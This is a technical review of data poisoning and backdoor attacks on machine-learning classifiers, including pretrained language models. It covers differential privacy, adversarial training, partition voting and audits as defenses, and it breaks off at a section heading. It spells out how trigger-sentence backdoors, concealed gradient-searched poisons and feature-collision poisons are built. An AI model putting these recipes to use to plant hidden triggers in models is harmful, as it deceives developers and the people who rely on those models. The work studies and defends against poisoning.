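# Differentially private training and adversarial training as defenses against data poisoning and backdoors, and how far they have been tested on large datasets

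## Poisoned training data and the two defenses

In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the training code or the finished model. Developers of large models are exposed to this because they gather much of their data from the public web, users and outside contractors, and nobody reads most of it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real cases. Tay learned from its conversations with users and picked up offensive statements from them.

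Two of the proposed defenses change the training procedure. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the model. Adversarial training includes inputs altered to make the model fail. Researchers originally developed differentially private training to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, and adversarial training to protect trained models against manipulated inputs. Both were later proposed as defenses against poisoning.

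### A backdoor in a film-review classifier

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, poisoned a small recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, trained on 10,000 reviews from IMDB. They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at a random place in some negative reviews, relabeled those reviews as positive and added them to the training set. Nothing else in those reviews supports a positive label, so the network learns to rely on the inserted sentence. Anyone can then get a scathing review classified as positive by adding that sentence. The network classifies other reviews about as well as it would without the poisoning.

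This is a backdoor, a behavior that poisoning plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger here is a sentence, but it can also be a single word or a visual pattern. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early example with images, a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a special sticker on it.

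Four quantities describe such an attack. The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned training records, and the poison rate is that number divided by the size of the training set. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Dai and Chen varied the poison count and the length of the trigger sentence, tested each model on 300 triggered negative reviews, and averaged over five runs:

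| Poison count (k) | Poison rate | Attack success, 5-word trigger | Attack success, 10-word trigger | Attack success, 15-word trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | – | – | 84.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 83.6–84.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% | 84.0–84.4% |
| 200 | 2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 84.0–84.3% |
| 500 | 5% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 84.1–84.3% |

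The last column shows why backdoors are hard to notice. A developer who checks only clean accuracy sees a drop of less than one percentage point, which could equally be chance. However, the success rates slightly overstate the backdoors' effect, because some of the "successes" in the top row of attacks are probably ordinary mistakes. A model with 84.5% clean accuracy gets roughly one review in six wrong even without a backdoor.

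Much lower poison rates can suffice. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 67,439 labeled snippets from film reviews, using the phrase "James Bond: No Time to Die" as the trigger. Fifty poisoned examples, about 0.07% of the data, gave a 100% attack success rate, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst. They then used a gradient-based search to rewrite the poisoned examples so that none contained any part of the trigger phrase. One rewritten example was "J flows brilliant is great". Fifty of these still gave a 49% attack success rate for the same trigger, and searching the training set for "James Bond" will not find them.

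One hundred poisoned reviews make up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.0001% of a dataset of 100 million. A larger dataset is therefore safer if an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of it, rather than a fixed number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of examples, regardless of the dataset's size.

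A defense needs both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) note in *Pick your Poison* that a defender can always remove a backdoor by resetting the model's weights, but this also removes everything useful the model has learned. An attack success rate near zero therefore means little unless the drop in clean accuracy is also known.

### Targeted poisoning and availability attacks

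Backdoors require the attacker to touch the input at test time, to add the sentence or the sticker. Targeted poisoning does without that. It makes the model misclassify one chosen, unmodified input, for instance one particular photograph. A common recipe, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe under the name of feature collision, starts from an ordinary training image b of the class into which the attacker wants the photograph to fall. The attacker then looks for an image x that minimizes

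‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the target photograph, f gives the features that a neural network computes from an image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poison toward the target in the network's internal representation. The second keeps it looking like b. To a human the result is a picture of, say, a dog with the correct label "dog", but it sits next to the target as far as the network is concerned, and training on enough of these can drag the target across the boundary. The labels are all correct, so checking labels does not help.

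An availability attack aims to lower the model's accuracy in general. Goldblum and colleagues' survey also describes an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate email. Once those messages enter the training set labeled "spam", the filter starts to reject legitimate email. Cinà and colleagues call this kind of poisoning indiscriminate. Unlike targeted and backdoor poisoning, it causes a visible drop in accuracy on clean data. NIST, the US standards institute, also lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning separately in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

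### What differential privacy means

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, and a single trained model cannot have it or lack it. The procedure must involve chance, so that the same data can yield different models on different runs. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two training sets D and D′ adjacent if one of them contains a single record that the other lacks and they are otherwise the same. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

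Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε, the privacy budget, give a stronger guarantee. Abadi and colleagues want δ to stay below one divided by the size of the dataset, because δ is roughly the probability with which the guarantee may fail altogether.

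Suppose S is the set of models that classify a particular negative review as positive, and that training without a certain record produces such a model 10% of the time. With ε = 0.1, adding the record can raise that to about 11%. With ε = 1, the ceiling is about 27%. With ε = 3, the formula gives 201%, so it places no useful limit on this probability. It still limits rare outcomes, since a probability of 0.1% can rise to no more than about 2%. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so a record cannot make an outcome much less likely either.

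The definition puts no condition on what the record contains, so it treats a carefully optimized poison the same as an honest review. This makes a privacy guarantee relevant to security. Abadi and colleagues already allowed for an attacker who controls some or even all of the other records, for example when the data comes from a crowd. But the definition concerns one record at a time. Adding a poison takes one step between adjacent datasets, while altering an existing record takes two, a removal and an addition. The guarantee for k records weakens quickly as k grows. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found a matching pattern in experiments, where private learners became vulnerable once the attacker could poison enough examples.

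### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm takes a small batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a change of the parameters would make the errors worse fastest) and moves the parameters a little the other way. Nothing in this procedure limits the size of one example's gradient. DP-SGD, the private version from Abadi and colleagues, adds the limit and then adds noise. With N training records, an average batch size L, a clipping norm C, a noise scale σ and a learning rate η, one step goes as follows:

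1. Sample a batch. Each record enters it independently with probability L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to norm C, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. A longer one shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
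6. Divide by L to get a noisy average g̃.
7. Update the parameters θ to θ − η·g̃.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still gives the same step, except that it divides by the actual batch size instead of the average.

Suppose the training set holds 10,000 reviews, 100 of them poisoned, and L is 100, so a batch contains one poisoned review on average. In such a batch, each of the 99 clean reviews pushes the model with strength −0.2 and the poisoned one pushes with strength 50, where positive means toward the attacker's goal. Without clipping, the sum is 50 − 19.8 = 30.2 and the average is 0.302, so the one poisoned review determines the direction of the step. Clipping with C = 1 leaves the clean gradients unchanged and shrinks the poisoned one to 1. The sum is then 1 − 19.8 = −18.8 and the average is −0.188, so the model moves in the direction the clean reviews push it.

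*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that DP-SGD must clip each example's gradient before averaging. Many engineers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, but they usually do so after averaging. In the example, clipping after averaging would have no effect, because the unclipped average of 0.302 is already below 1. The guide adds that computing a separate gradient for each example is the slowest part of the algorithm. It also warns that some papers report the noise as σ and others as σ times C, so their figures may not be directly comparable.

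Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, because a record's clipped gradient still affects the model. Clean data also does little to counteract the poison, since ordinary reviews do not contain the trigger sentence and most barely affect how the model responds to it. Noise therefore has to mask the influence that remains after clipping. With σ = 4 and C = 1, the noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.04 in any one direction, and a single record contributes at most 0.01. Over 10,000 steps, one record appears in about 100 batches, so its contributions add up to at most about 1 (in units of the learning rate), while the noise accumulates to a standard deviation of 4. That is enough to mask one poisoned record, but a hundred that all push the same way can contribute up to about 100, which is 25 times the noise's standard deviation. This rough worst-case estimate assumes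 that every poison pushes at full strength throughout training, but it shows why the guarantee is good against one record and much weaker against many.

To turn such settings into a privacy budget, ε, DP-SGD needs a privacy accountant, which adds up the privacy loss from all the steps. For these values (batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001), the accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training run, so the new accountant strengthened the guarantee without extra noise. For a given noise scale, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps and in proportion to the share of the data in each batch.

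Differentially private training also impairs learning from clean data. The noise affects every parameter, including those unrelated to any attack. Clipping limits large gradients whether they come from poisoned examples or from legitimate but unusual ones, so the model also learns less from rare cases.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training comes from a different problem. Image classifiers that work well on ordinary pictures often fail on pictures that differ from them by an amount no human would notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a model would have to satisfy to withstand such changes:

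min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖u‖ ≤ r of Loss(θ, x + u, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, u the alteration, and r the perturbation radius, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by at most r. (They and many others write r as ε, which is unrelated to the privacy budget.) Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within the radius, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss on unaltered inputs.

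Adversarial training implements the formula as two nested loops. The inner loop alters the image to attack the current model. It starts from a random point within radius r of the original image, then repeatedly computes how the loss depends on each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and limits each pixel's total change to r. The outer loop takes a normal training step on the altered image with the original label. This procedure needs several gradient computations for each one in ordinary training.

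It follows from the formula that if the loss is small for every allowed alteration, no attack within the radius can succeed. The weak point is the inner loop, which finds a bad alteration but cannot show that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as strong evidence that the search is good enough, but acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

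Those attacks altered test inputs, but adversarial training might also help against altered training inputs, for two reasons. Many targeted poisons are images with small, optimized alterations, and a model that has learned to respond in the same way to everything within radius r of an image should learn little from those alterations. Also, a backdoor makes a small pattern override everything else in the input, and adversarial training penalizes a model when small patterns have that effect.

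Neither reason is a proof, and the film reviews show a weakness in the argument. The inner loop changes the input x but keeps the label y, so if the attacker has changed the label, adversarial training teaches the model to give the wrong answer for a whole neighborhood of inputs. A sticker or an inserted sentence may also change the input by far more than any radius the defender would choose. Goldblum and colleagues describe a more direct adaptation, simulated-poison training, in which the defender deliberately poisons the training data and trains the model to ignore the poisons. Even this method has no guarantee comparable to the differential privacy inequality, which holds for any record, whatever it contains.

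Filtering tries to remove poisoned examples before training. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) did this for the film-review attack by locating the words of the trigger sentence. Repair changes the finished model, for instance by training it further on a small set of trusted data. DP-SGD and adversarial training instead leave the poisoned examples in the dataset and change what the model learns from them.

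In 2023, Lukas and Kerschbaum wrote that researchers had tested defenses of this last kind, such as differentially private training and a variant of adversarial training, only on datasets of at most 100,000 samples.

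## What differential privacy proves about poisoned records

Differentially private training comes with a mathematical limit on how much poisoned records can achieve. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proved this limit, so it holds without experimental testing and for training sets of any size. Its strength depends on the number of poisoned records and the privacy budget, and for many values that occur in practice it guarantees little protection.

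### The attacker's expected cost

Ma and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who knows the whole training set, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, and who may change, add or delete up to k records. Only the random draws of the actual training run stay hidden. A cost function C assigns a number to every possible model, and the number is low when the model does what the attacker wants. It could measure the distance to a model the attacker prefers, or the loss on a few inputs that carry the attacker's labels. Because training involves chance, the attacker can only aim at an average:

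J(D) = E[ C(M(D)) ]

Here D is the training set and M(D) is the random model produced by training on it. For the film reviews of Dai and Chen, let C be 1 if the model still classifies a particular triggered review as negative, and 0 if it classifies the review as positive. J is then the probability that the attack on this review fails.

Suppose that M is differentially private with budget ε and δ = 0, and that C is never negative. Then for every poisoned dataset D̃ that differs from D in at most k records,

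J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof starts with a single record. For a cost that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve of tail probabilities:

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[ C(M(D)) > a ] da

For any fixed a, the set of models with cost greater than a is one of the outcome sets S in the definition of differential privacy. So each tail probability under D is at most e^ε times the same probability under a dataset D̃ that differs by one record. Integrating over a gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃), which is the theorem for k = 1. For larger k, we change D into D̃ one record at a time. Each change can divide J by at most e^ε, so k changes can divide it by at most e^(kε). The argument does not depend on the model, the loss function or the content of the poisons.

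It follows that an attacker who wants to cut the expected cost by a factor τ must poison at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

records. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, a tenfold cut takes at least 3 records at ε = 1 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 the formula gives one record, which is no protection. Budgets of that size are common. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results from 2022 in which private training needed ε of about 8 to exceed 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best accuracy at ε of about 1 was only 60%.

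The theorem has a counterpart for costs that are never positive, J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D), which is often more useful. If C is −1 when the triggered review is classified as positive and 0 otherwise, the attack's probability of success can grow by at most a factor of e^(kε). If a model trained on clean data would misclassify the review 1% of the time, then at ε = 0.1 ten poisoned records can raise that to at most 2.7%, and thirty to at most 20%. At 47 poisoned records, this bound exceeds 100%. The original inequality still limits the attack, but it guarantees only that the attack fails at least about 0.9% of the time.

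Neither inequality includes the size of the training set, so for a given ε the bound depends on the number of poisons, not their share of the data. If an attacker can place a fixed number of records, the defender can therefore collect more clean data without weakening the guarantee. But the ε needed for a useful guarantee falls quickly as the number of poisons grows. Against 250 poisons, ruling out a tenfold cut requires an ε below 0.01. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of the data, the exponent kε grows in proportion to the dataset, and the bound soon becomes useless. For DP-SGD, an altered record again counts as two.

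### Why a nonzero δ weakens the bound

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which never gives δ = 0. For this case Ma and colleagues need the extra assumption that the cost cannot exceed some maximum C̄, because an outcome of probability δ could otherwise hide an arbitrarily large change in cost. With costs between 0 and C̄, the bound becomes

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c, where c = C̄δ / (e^ε − 1)

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative. Each step from one dataset to the next now loses a factor e^ε and also a small amount proportional to δ, and these amounts add up. With δ = 0 an attacker can never bring the expected cost all the way to zero. With δ > 0 there is always a finite number of records after which the bound allows it. In the film-review example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, that number is 93.

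The difference is slight for ordinary purposes, since after 93 steps the version without δ guarantees only that the attack fails about once in 11,000 training runs. The difference is larger for rare events. If a clean model would show some behavior with probability one in a million, ten poisons at ε = 0.1 can raise that probability to 2.7 in a million when δ = 0 and to about 170 in a million when δ = 0.00001.

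### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how close an attacker can get to the limit. They targeted logistic regression and ridge regression, two simple linear models, made private by adding either a random term to the training objective or noise to the finished parameters. They did not attack DP-SGD. The attack that generally worked best first solved an easier problem in which it could change every training record, with a penalty for larger changes, and kept the k records that had changed most. It then optimized those records by gradient descent, averaging over random draws of the learner's noise.

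On 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records had little effect, but the attack improved steadily as their number rose to 100. On medical records of 310 patients, again with ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to get a cluster of ten patients with abnormal vertebrae classified as normal. With up to 100 poisoned records, the average loss on the attacker's labels fell below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability. In a third experiment, with 1,598 wines and ε = 1, 100 poisoned records (6.3% of the data) raised the predicted quality of a bad wine.

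These successes are consistent with the theorem, which rules out almost nothing at these settings. For 100 records at ε = 0.1, e^(−kε) is about 0.00005, and for the wines it is practically zero. The attacks still fell short of the theoretical limit in every experiment. Either private learners resist poisoning better than the general theorem can show, since it does not account for how a particular learner works, or the attacks were too weak. Ma and colleagues left this open.

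### The Gaussian form

Multiplying by e^ε for every record is wasteful when the noise is Gaussian. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe privacy as a guessing game. Someone looks at the trained model and guesses whether the training set was D or its neighbor D′. Training is μ-Gaussian private if this guess is at least as hard as telling two bell curves apart from a single draw, where both have standard deviation 1 and their centers lie μ apart. If the guesser wrongly answers "D′" with probability α, then he misses a real D′ with probability at least

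Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private.

They also prove that a μ-private procedure is kμ-private for groups of k records. To get a statement about poisoning from this, let the attack itself do the guessing: answer "poisoned" whenever the model gives the attacker's answer on the triggered review. The false-alarm rate is then p, the probability that a model trained on clean data gives this answer anyway. The probability of success after k poisons is at most

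Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ)

The DP-SGD run worked through earlier, with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, gives an example. A good approximation for μ is the share of the data in each batch, times the square root of the number of steps, divided by σ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that a Gaussian approximation of this kind comes close to the exact calculation in similar settings. Here it gives μ = 0.25. By the conversion formula of Dong and colleagues, this corresponds to ε of about 0.93 at δ = 0.00001, somewhat below the 1.26 from Abadi and colleagues' older accountant. For an attack with p = 1%, the ceilings are:

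| Poisons added (k) | Ceiling on success from ε = 0.93 | Ceiling on success from μ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 16% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 57% |
| 15 | 100% | 92% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.6% |

Both columns describe the same training run. The Gaussian column is lower only because it keeps the whole relation between false alarms and misses instead of reducing it to one pair (ε, δ). For a hundred poisoned records, kμ is 25, which matches the earlier rough estimate of 25 standard deviations, and no protection is left. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) shows how to find the exact μ of a run without the approximation, by taking the full privacy curve from a numerical accountant and finding the smallest μ that covers it.

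The starting point p matters as much as μ. Without poisoning, the film-review network misclassified 15.5% of ordinary reviews. With p = 15.5%, five poisoned records can raise the attack's success rate to 59%, compared with 14% when p is 1%. Noise and clipping make private models less accurate, so the measures that reduce μ tend to increase p.

Dataset size also affects μ. If the batch size, the noise scale and the number of passes over the data stay fixed, μ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records under the approximation. A dataset 100 times larger then tolerates about ten times as many poisoned records, but the tolerable poison rate falls by a factor of ten. Developers also tend to use larger batches for larger datasets, which partly offsets the increase in the number of poisoned records tolerated.

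### Certificates for single predictions

The bounds so far limit the probability that a training run goes wrong, but a user of the model would rather know whether poisoning could have changed the answer to one particular input. To find out, the defender trains many models with DP-SGD on the same data, each with fresh randomness, and chooses the class they predict most often. Let p₁ be the probability that a training run produces a model that predicts this class. With two classes, k poisoned records can lower this probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − kμ). The chosen class cannot change if this bound is above one half, which is true for every k below Φ⁻¹(p₁)/μ. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that this method classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds against k poisoned records.

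The defender cannot observe p₁ and has to estimate it from a finite number of trained models, so certificates take a lot of compute. Suppose that μ is 0.25 and that every trained model gives the same answer. With 100 models, the defender can be 99% confident that p₁ is at least 95.5%, which certifies the answer against 6 poisons. Training 1,000 models raises this to 10 poisons, and training 10,000 raises it to 13.

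In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) derived certificates of this type for DP-SGD. They used Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes it easy to add up the privacy loss over many training steps. To handle k poisons, they treated the group as one record that enters a batch whenever at least one of its members does. If each record enters with probability q, the group enters with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

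*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* found a mistake in Liu and colleagues' analysis. Their proof assumes that a group of k poisoned records can shift the summed gradient by at most the clipping norm, but DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately. When all k records land in the same batch, they can shift the sum by up to k times the clipping norm. The noise is then k times weaker relative to the group's effect than the proof assumes, so the certificates for more than one poisoned record overstated robustness.

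The simple correction of dividing the noise by k overcorrects because it treats any batch with at least one poison as if it contained all k. With ten poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and batches of 128, a batch contains at least one poison about 2.5% of the time and two or more only about 0.03% of the time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* therefore uses the actual probability of each possible number of poisons in a batch.

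The method also treats additions and removals separately. An attacker who makes k changes can split them between adding and removing records in k + 1 ways. It certifies the prediction against each split and keeps the worst result. An analysis that merges the splits from the start has to guard against an attacker who combines the advantages of all of them, which no real attacker can do.

For each combination i, the method works with a privacy profile δᵢ(ε), the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds at each value of ε. By the definition of differential privacy, the winner's share after poisoning is at least e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δᵢ(ε)). This is true for every ε, so the defender may choose the value that gives the highest result. The same argument limits how far the runner-up's share p₂ can rise. The prediction is safe if, for every i,

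max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δᵢ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δᵢ(ε)) > 1

(ε may also be negative here.) No better certificate for DP-SGD is possible without looking inside the learning problem.

The experiments used MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with a noise scale of 3 and mostly eight passes over the data. The new analysis certified more predictions than the Rényi accounting did. Under the Gaussian approximation, μ is about 0.048 for the CIFAR-10 runs, so in a two-class problem a prediction with p₁ = 99% would be safe against 48 poisoned images, or about 0.1% of the training set. All the models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. The certificates cover the 50,000 or 60,000 images used in the final training and rely on the ImageNet data being clean.

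### Triggers at test time

A certificate that covers only the training data guarantees that k poisoned records do not change the model's answer to a given input, even if that input contains a backdoor trigger. Adding the trigger to an input can still change the answer, because some triggers would fool even a model trained on clean data.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* closes the gap for small triggers. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the test image as well, and the noise partly hides the trigger in the way that DP-SGD's noise partly hides a record. If the trigger moves the image by a distance r and the noise has standard deviation s, the trigger contributes r/s to the guessing game. In the Gaussian approximation the two attacks combine like the sides of a right triangle:

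√( (kμ)² + (r/s)² )

In the CIFAR-10 example with p₁ = 99%, the tolerable number of poisons falls from 48 to 24 when the trigger is twice as large as the noise's standard deviation. This assumes that the models still agree 99% of the time on noisy images, and that level of agreement is harder to reach with more noise.

The distances are small. One set of MNIST experiments allowed a test-time change of 0.2, measured as straight-line distance over all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change a single pixel by a fifth of its range. A sticker on a stop sign would far exceed this limit.

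The same framework covers poisons that alter existing training images only slightly, as in feature collision. Here the defender also adds noise to the training images, which hides part of each alteration before DP-SGD starts. If every alteration is as large as the noise's standard deviation, the bound on δ is 38% of the bound for poisons without a size limit.

### Voting over separate partitions

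Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, is a simpler way to limit a record's influence and needs no noise. It splits the training set into N separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing a record affects one part, and therefore at most one vote. If 90 of 100 models vote for "cat" and 10 for "dog", each poisoned record can narrow the lead of 80 by at most two, so 39 poisoned records cannot change the outcome. This certificate is exact and does not depend on chance or on an estimate of p₁.

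The drawback is that each model is trained on little data, only 500 images when CIFAR-10 is split into 100 parts. Using more parts makes the vote tolerate more poisons but makes the individual models worse, and even a unanimous vote of 100 models withstands only 49 poisons. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reduced this trade-off by cutting the data into smaller pieces and reusing each piece in several models. At the same clean accuracy, this raised the certified share of predictions by up to 3.05% on MNIST and 3.87% on CIFAR-10.

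Partition voting can also be described in terms of differential privacy. If one of the N models is picked at random, the probability that it was not trained on any poisoned records is 1 − k/N. The procedure is therefore private with ε = 0 and δ = k/N, and the guarantee weakens linearly as k grows. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* uses this description to combine partition voting with noise on the test image and compare the result with DP-SGD.

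In the two-class example, the two methods' guarantees cover nearly the same number of poisons, 48 for DP-SGD and 49 for a unanimous vote of 100 partitions, but DP-SGD requires more computation. The hundred small models together process each training image once per pass, as a single ordinary model would. A DP-SGD certificate needs many complete private training runs, and the experiments used 50 altered copies of every image within each run. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* acknowledges this overhead and notes that the runs can be done in parallel before the model is used, but it does not give the total number of models.

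Partition voting also gains more from additional data. If 500 images are enough to train an acceptable model, a dataset 100 times larger supports 100 times as many parts and tolerates about 100 times as many poisoned images, so the tolerable poison rate stays constant. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* puts forward the still unproven claim that no defense can do fundamentally better than this as datasets grow.

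### Smoothing over noisy training sets

RAB, a backdoor defense by Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023), adds noise to the training data instead of the gradients. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to the images in each of many copies of the training set, trains a model on each copy, and combines the models' predictions by vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* classifies RAB as randomized smoothing, a technique researchers first used against altered test inputs.

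The calculation for a Gaussian mechanism shows how much poisoning such a vote can withstand. If the attacker moves k training images by a distance r each, the whole training set moves by r√k. With noise of standard deviation s, a two-class prediction is safe as long as r√k/s stays below Φ⁻¹(p₁). For p₁ = 99%, this allows 5 poisoned images when the trigger is as large as the noise's standard deviation, and 541 when it is a tenth as large. So this approach can tolerate many more poisoned images than DP-SGD if the trigger is faint, but very few if it is conspicuous. Noise on the images also does not hide a changed label. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* counts RAB among the methods whose definition of robustness does not cover joint changes to training and test data.

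A defender can also add noise to the labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the defender trains many classifiers on randomly flipped labels. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) explains that a larger margin in the classifiers' vote certifies against more label changes. If labels are binary and the defender flips each one with probability 0.4, one changed label alters the probability of any resulting set of labels by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. This is differential privacy with ε of about 0.41, so an attacker must change at least 6 labels to cut the expected cost tenfold.

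### Measuring how loose the bound is

All these guarantees are upper limits on the attacker's influence, and the real influence may be much smaller. A privacy audit approaches it from below. The auditor chooses a poisoned record, trains many models with it and many without it, and tries to tell the two groups apart, usually by the model's loss on that record. If the test raises a false alarm with probability α and misses with probability β, then the definition of differential privacy requires

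ε ≥ ln( (1 − β − δ) / α )

Correct privacy accounting cannot give a smaller budget than this. The audit measures privacy by running a small poisoning attack. *Truth Serum* (2022) also combines poisoning with privacy attacks, but its attacks expose other people's records. It stresses that audits instead measure what leaks about the poison itself.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed a poison for this purpose, which they called ClipBKD. It places the record along the direction in which the training data varies least, so that other records interfere with it as little as possible. Modi and colleagues used ClipBKD and two simpler poisons in August 2026 to audit DP-SGD with a proven ε of 10. One of the simpler poisons was an ordinary image with a wrong label. The other, FGSM, was an image altered in small steps until the model predicted a chosen wrong class. For each audit they trained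 200 models with the poison and 200 without it:

| Poison | Dataset | Measured ε, plain DP-SGD | Measured ε, DP-SGD with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| FGSM | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

The highest value for plain DP-SGD is 3.46, about a third of the proven budget of 10. The gap is far wider in terms of probabilities, since e^10 is about 22,000 and e^3.46 is about 32. This gap does not by itself show that the theorem overstates the danger of a poisoned record by a factor of several hundred.

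But an audit can only establish a lower bound on ε. With 200 models in each group, even a test that makes no mistakes can only show that ε is at least about 4.2 at the usual confidence levels, unless the auditor adds assumptions. Modi and colleagues assumed, among other things, that the errors follow a Gaussian privacy curve, and they warn that this can inflate the measured values. Earlier audits with stronger attackers came much closer to the proven budget, in some cases within 30%. Several of those attackers could set their record's gradient directly, which someone who only uploads a review or a photograph cannot do. Others saw only the final model. The general bound for DP-SGD is nearly tight, so a much better one would have to assume a weaker attacker.

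The last column of the table shows the effect of a filter that Modi and colleagues added to DP-SGD. After every pass over the data, it drops the few records with the largest gradients in each class. Over the whole run, it removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in these experiments. The proven ε stays at 10 because a record's score depends only on that record and on a model that is already private, so two neighboring datasets remain neighbors after filtering. Older filters against poisoning need roughly 1% of the data to be poisoned before they detect anything, while this one often caught a single poisoned record. A measured ε of zero means that these audits found no trace of the poison, though a better audit might. Each audit takes 5 to 30 hours on 5 to 20 high-end GPUs.

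Auditing is also easier than attacking, because an auditor only has to detect a difference in the loss on one record, while an attacker has to change the model's answer. A backdoor can therefore fail almost every time even when the measured ε is 3.

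## Experiments with differentially private training

The theorems describe the worst possible attacker, and the audits suggest that real poisons do much less damage. In most experiments with actual attacks, DP-SGD stops attacks that use few poisoned records and fails against those that use many, but it withstands far more poisoned records than the theorems guarantee. Differential privacy may not be the cause of this protection, since many of the runs in which DP-SGD stopped the attack had no useful privacy guarantee.

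### The gradients of poisoned examples

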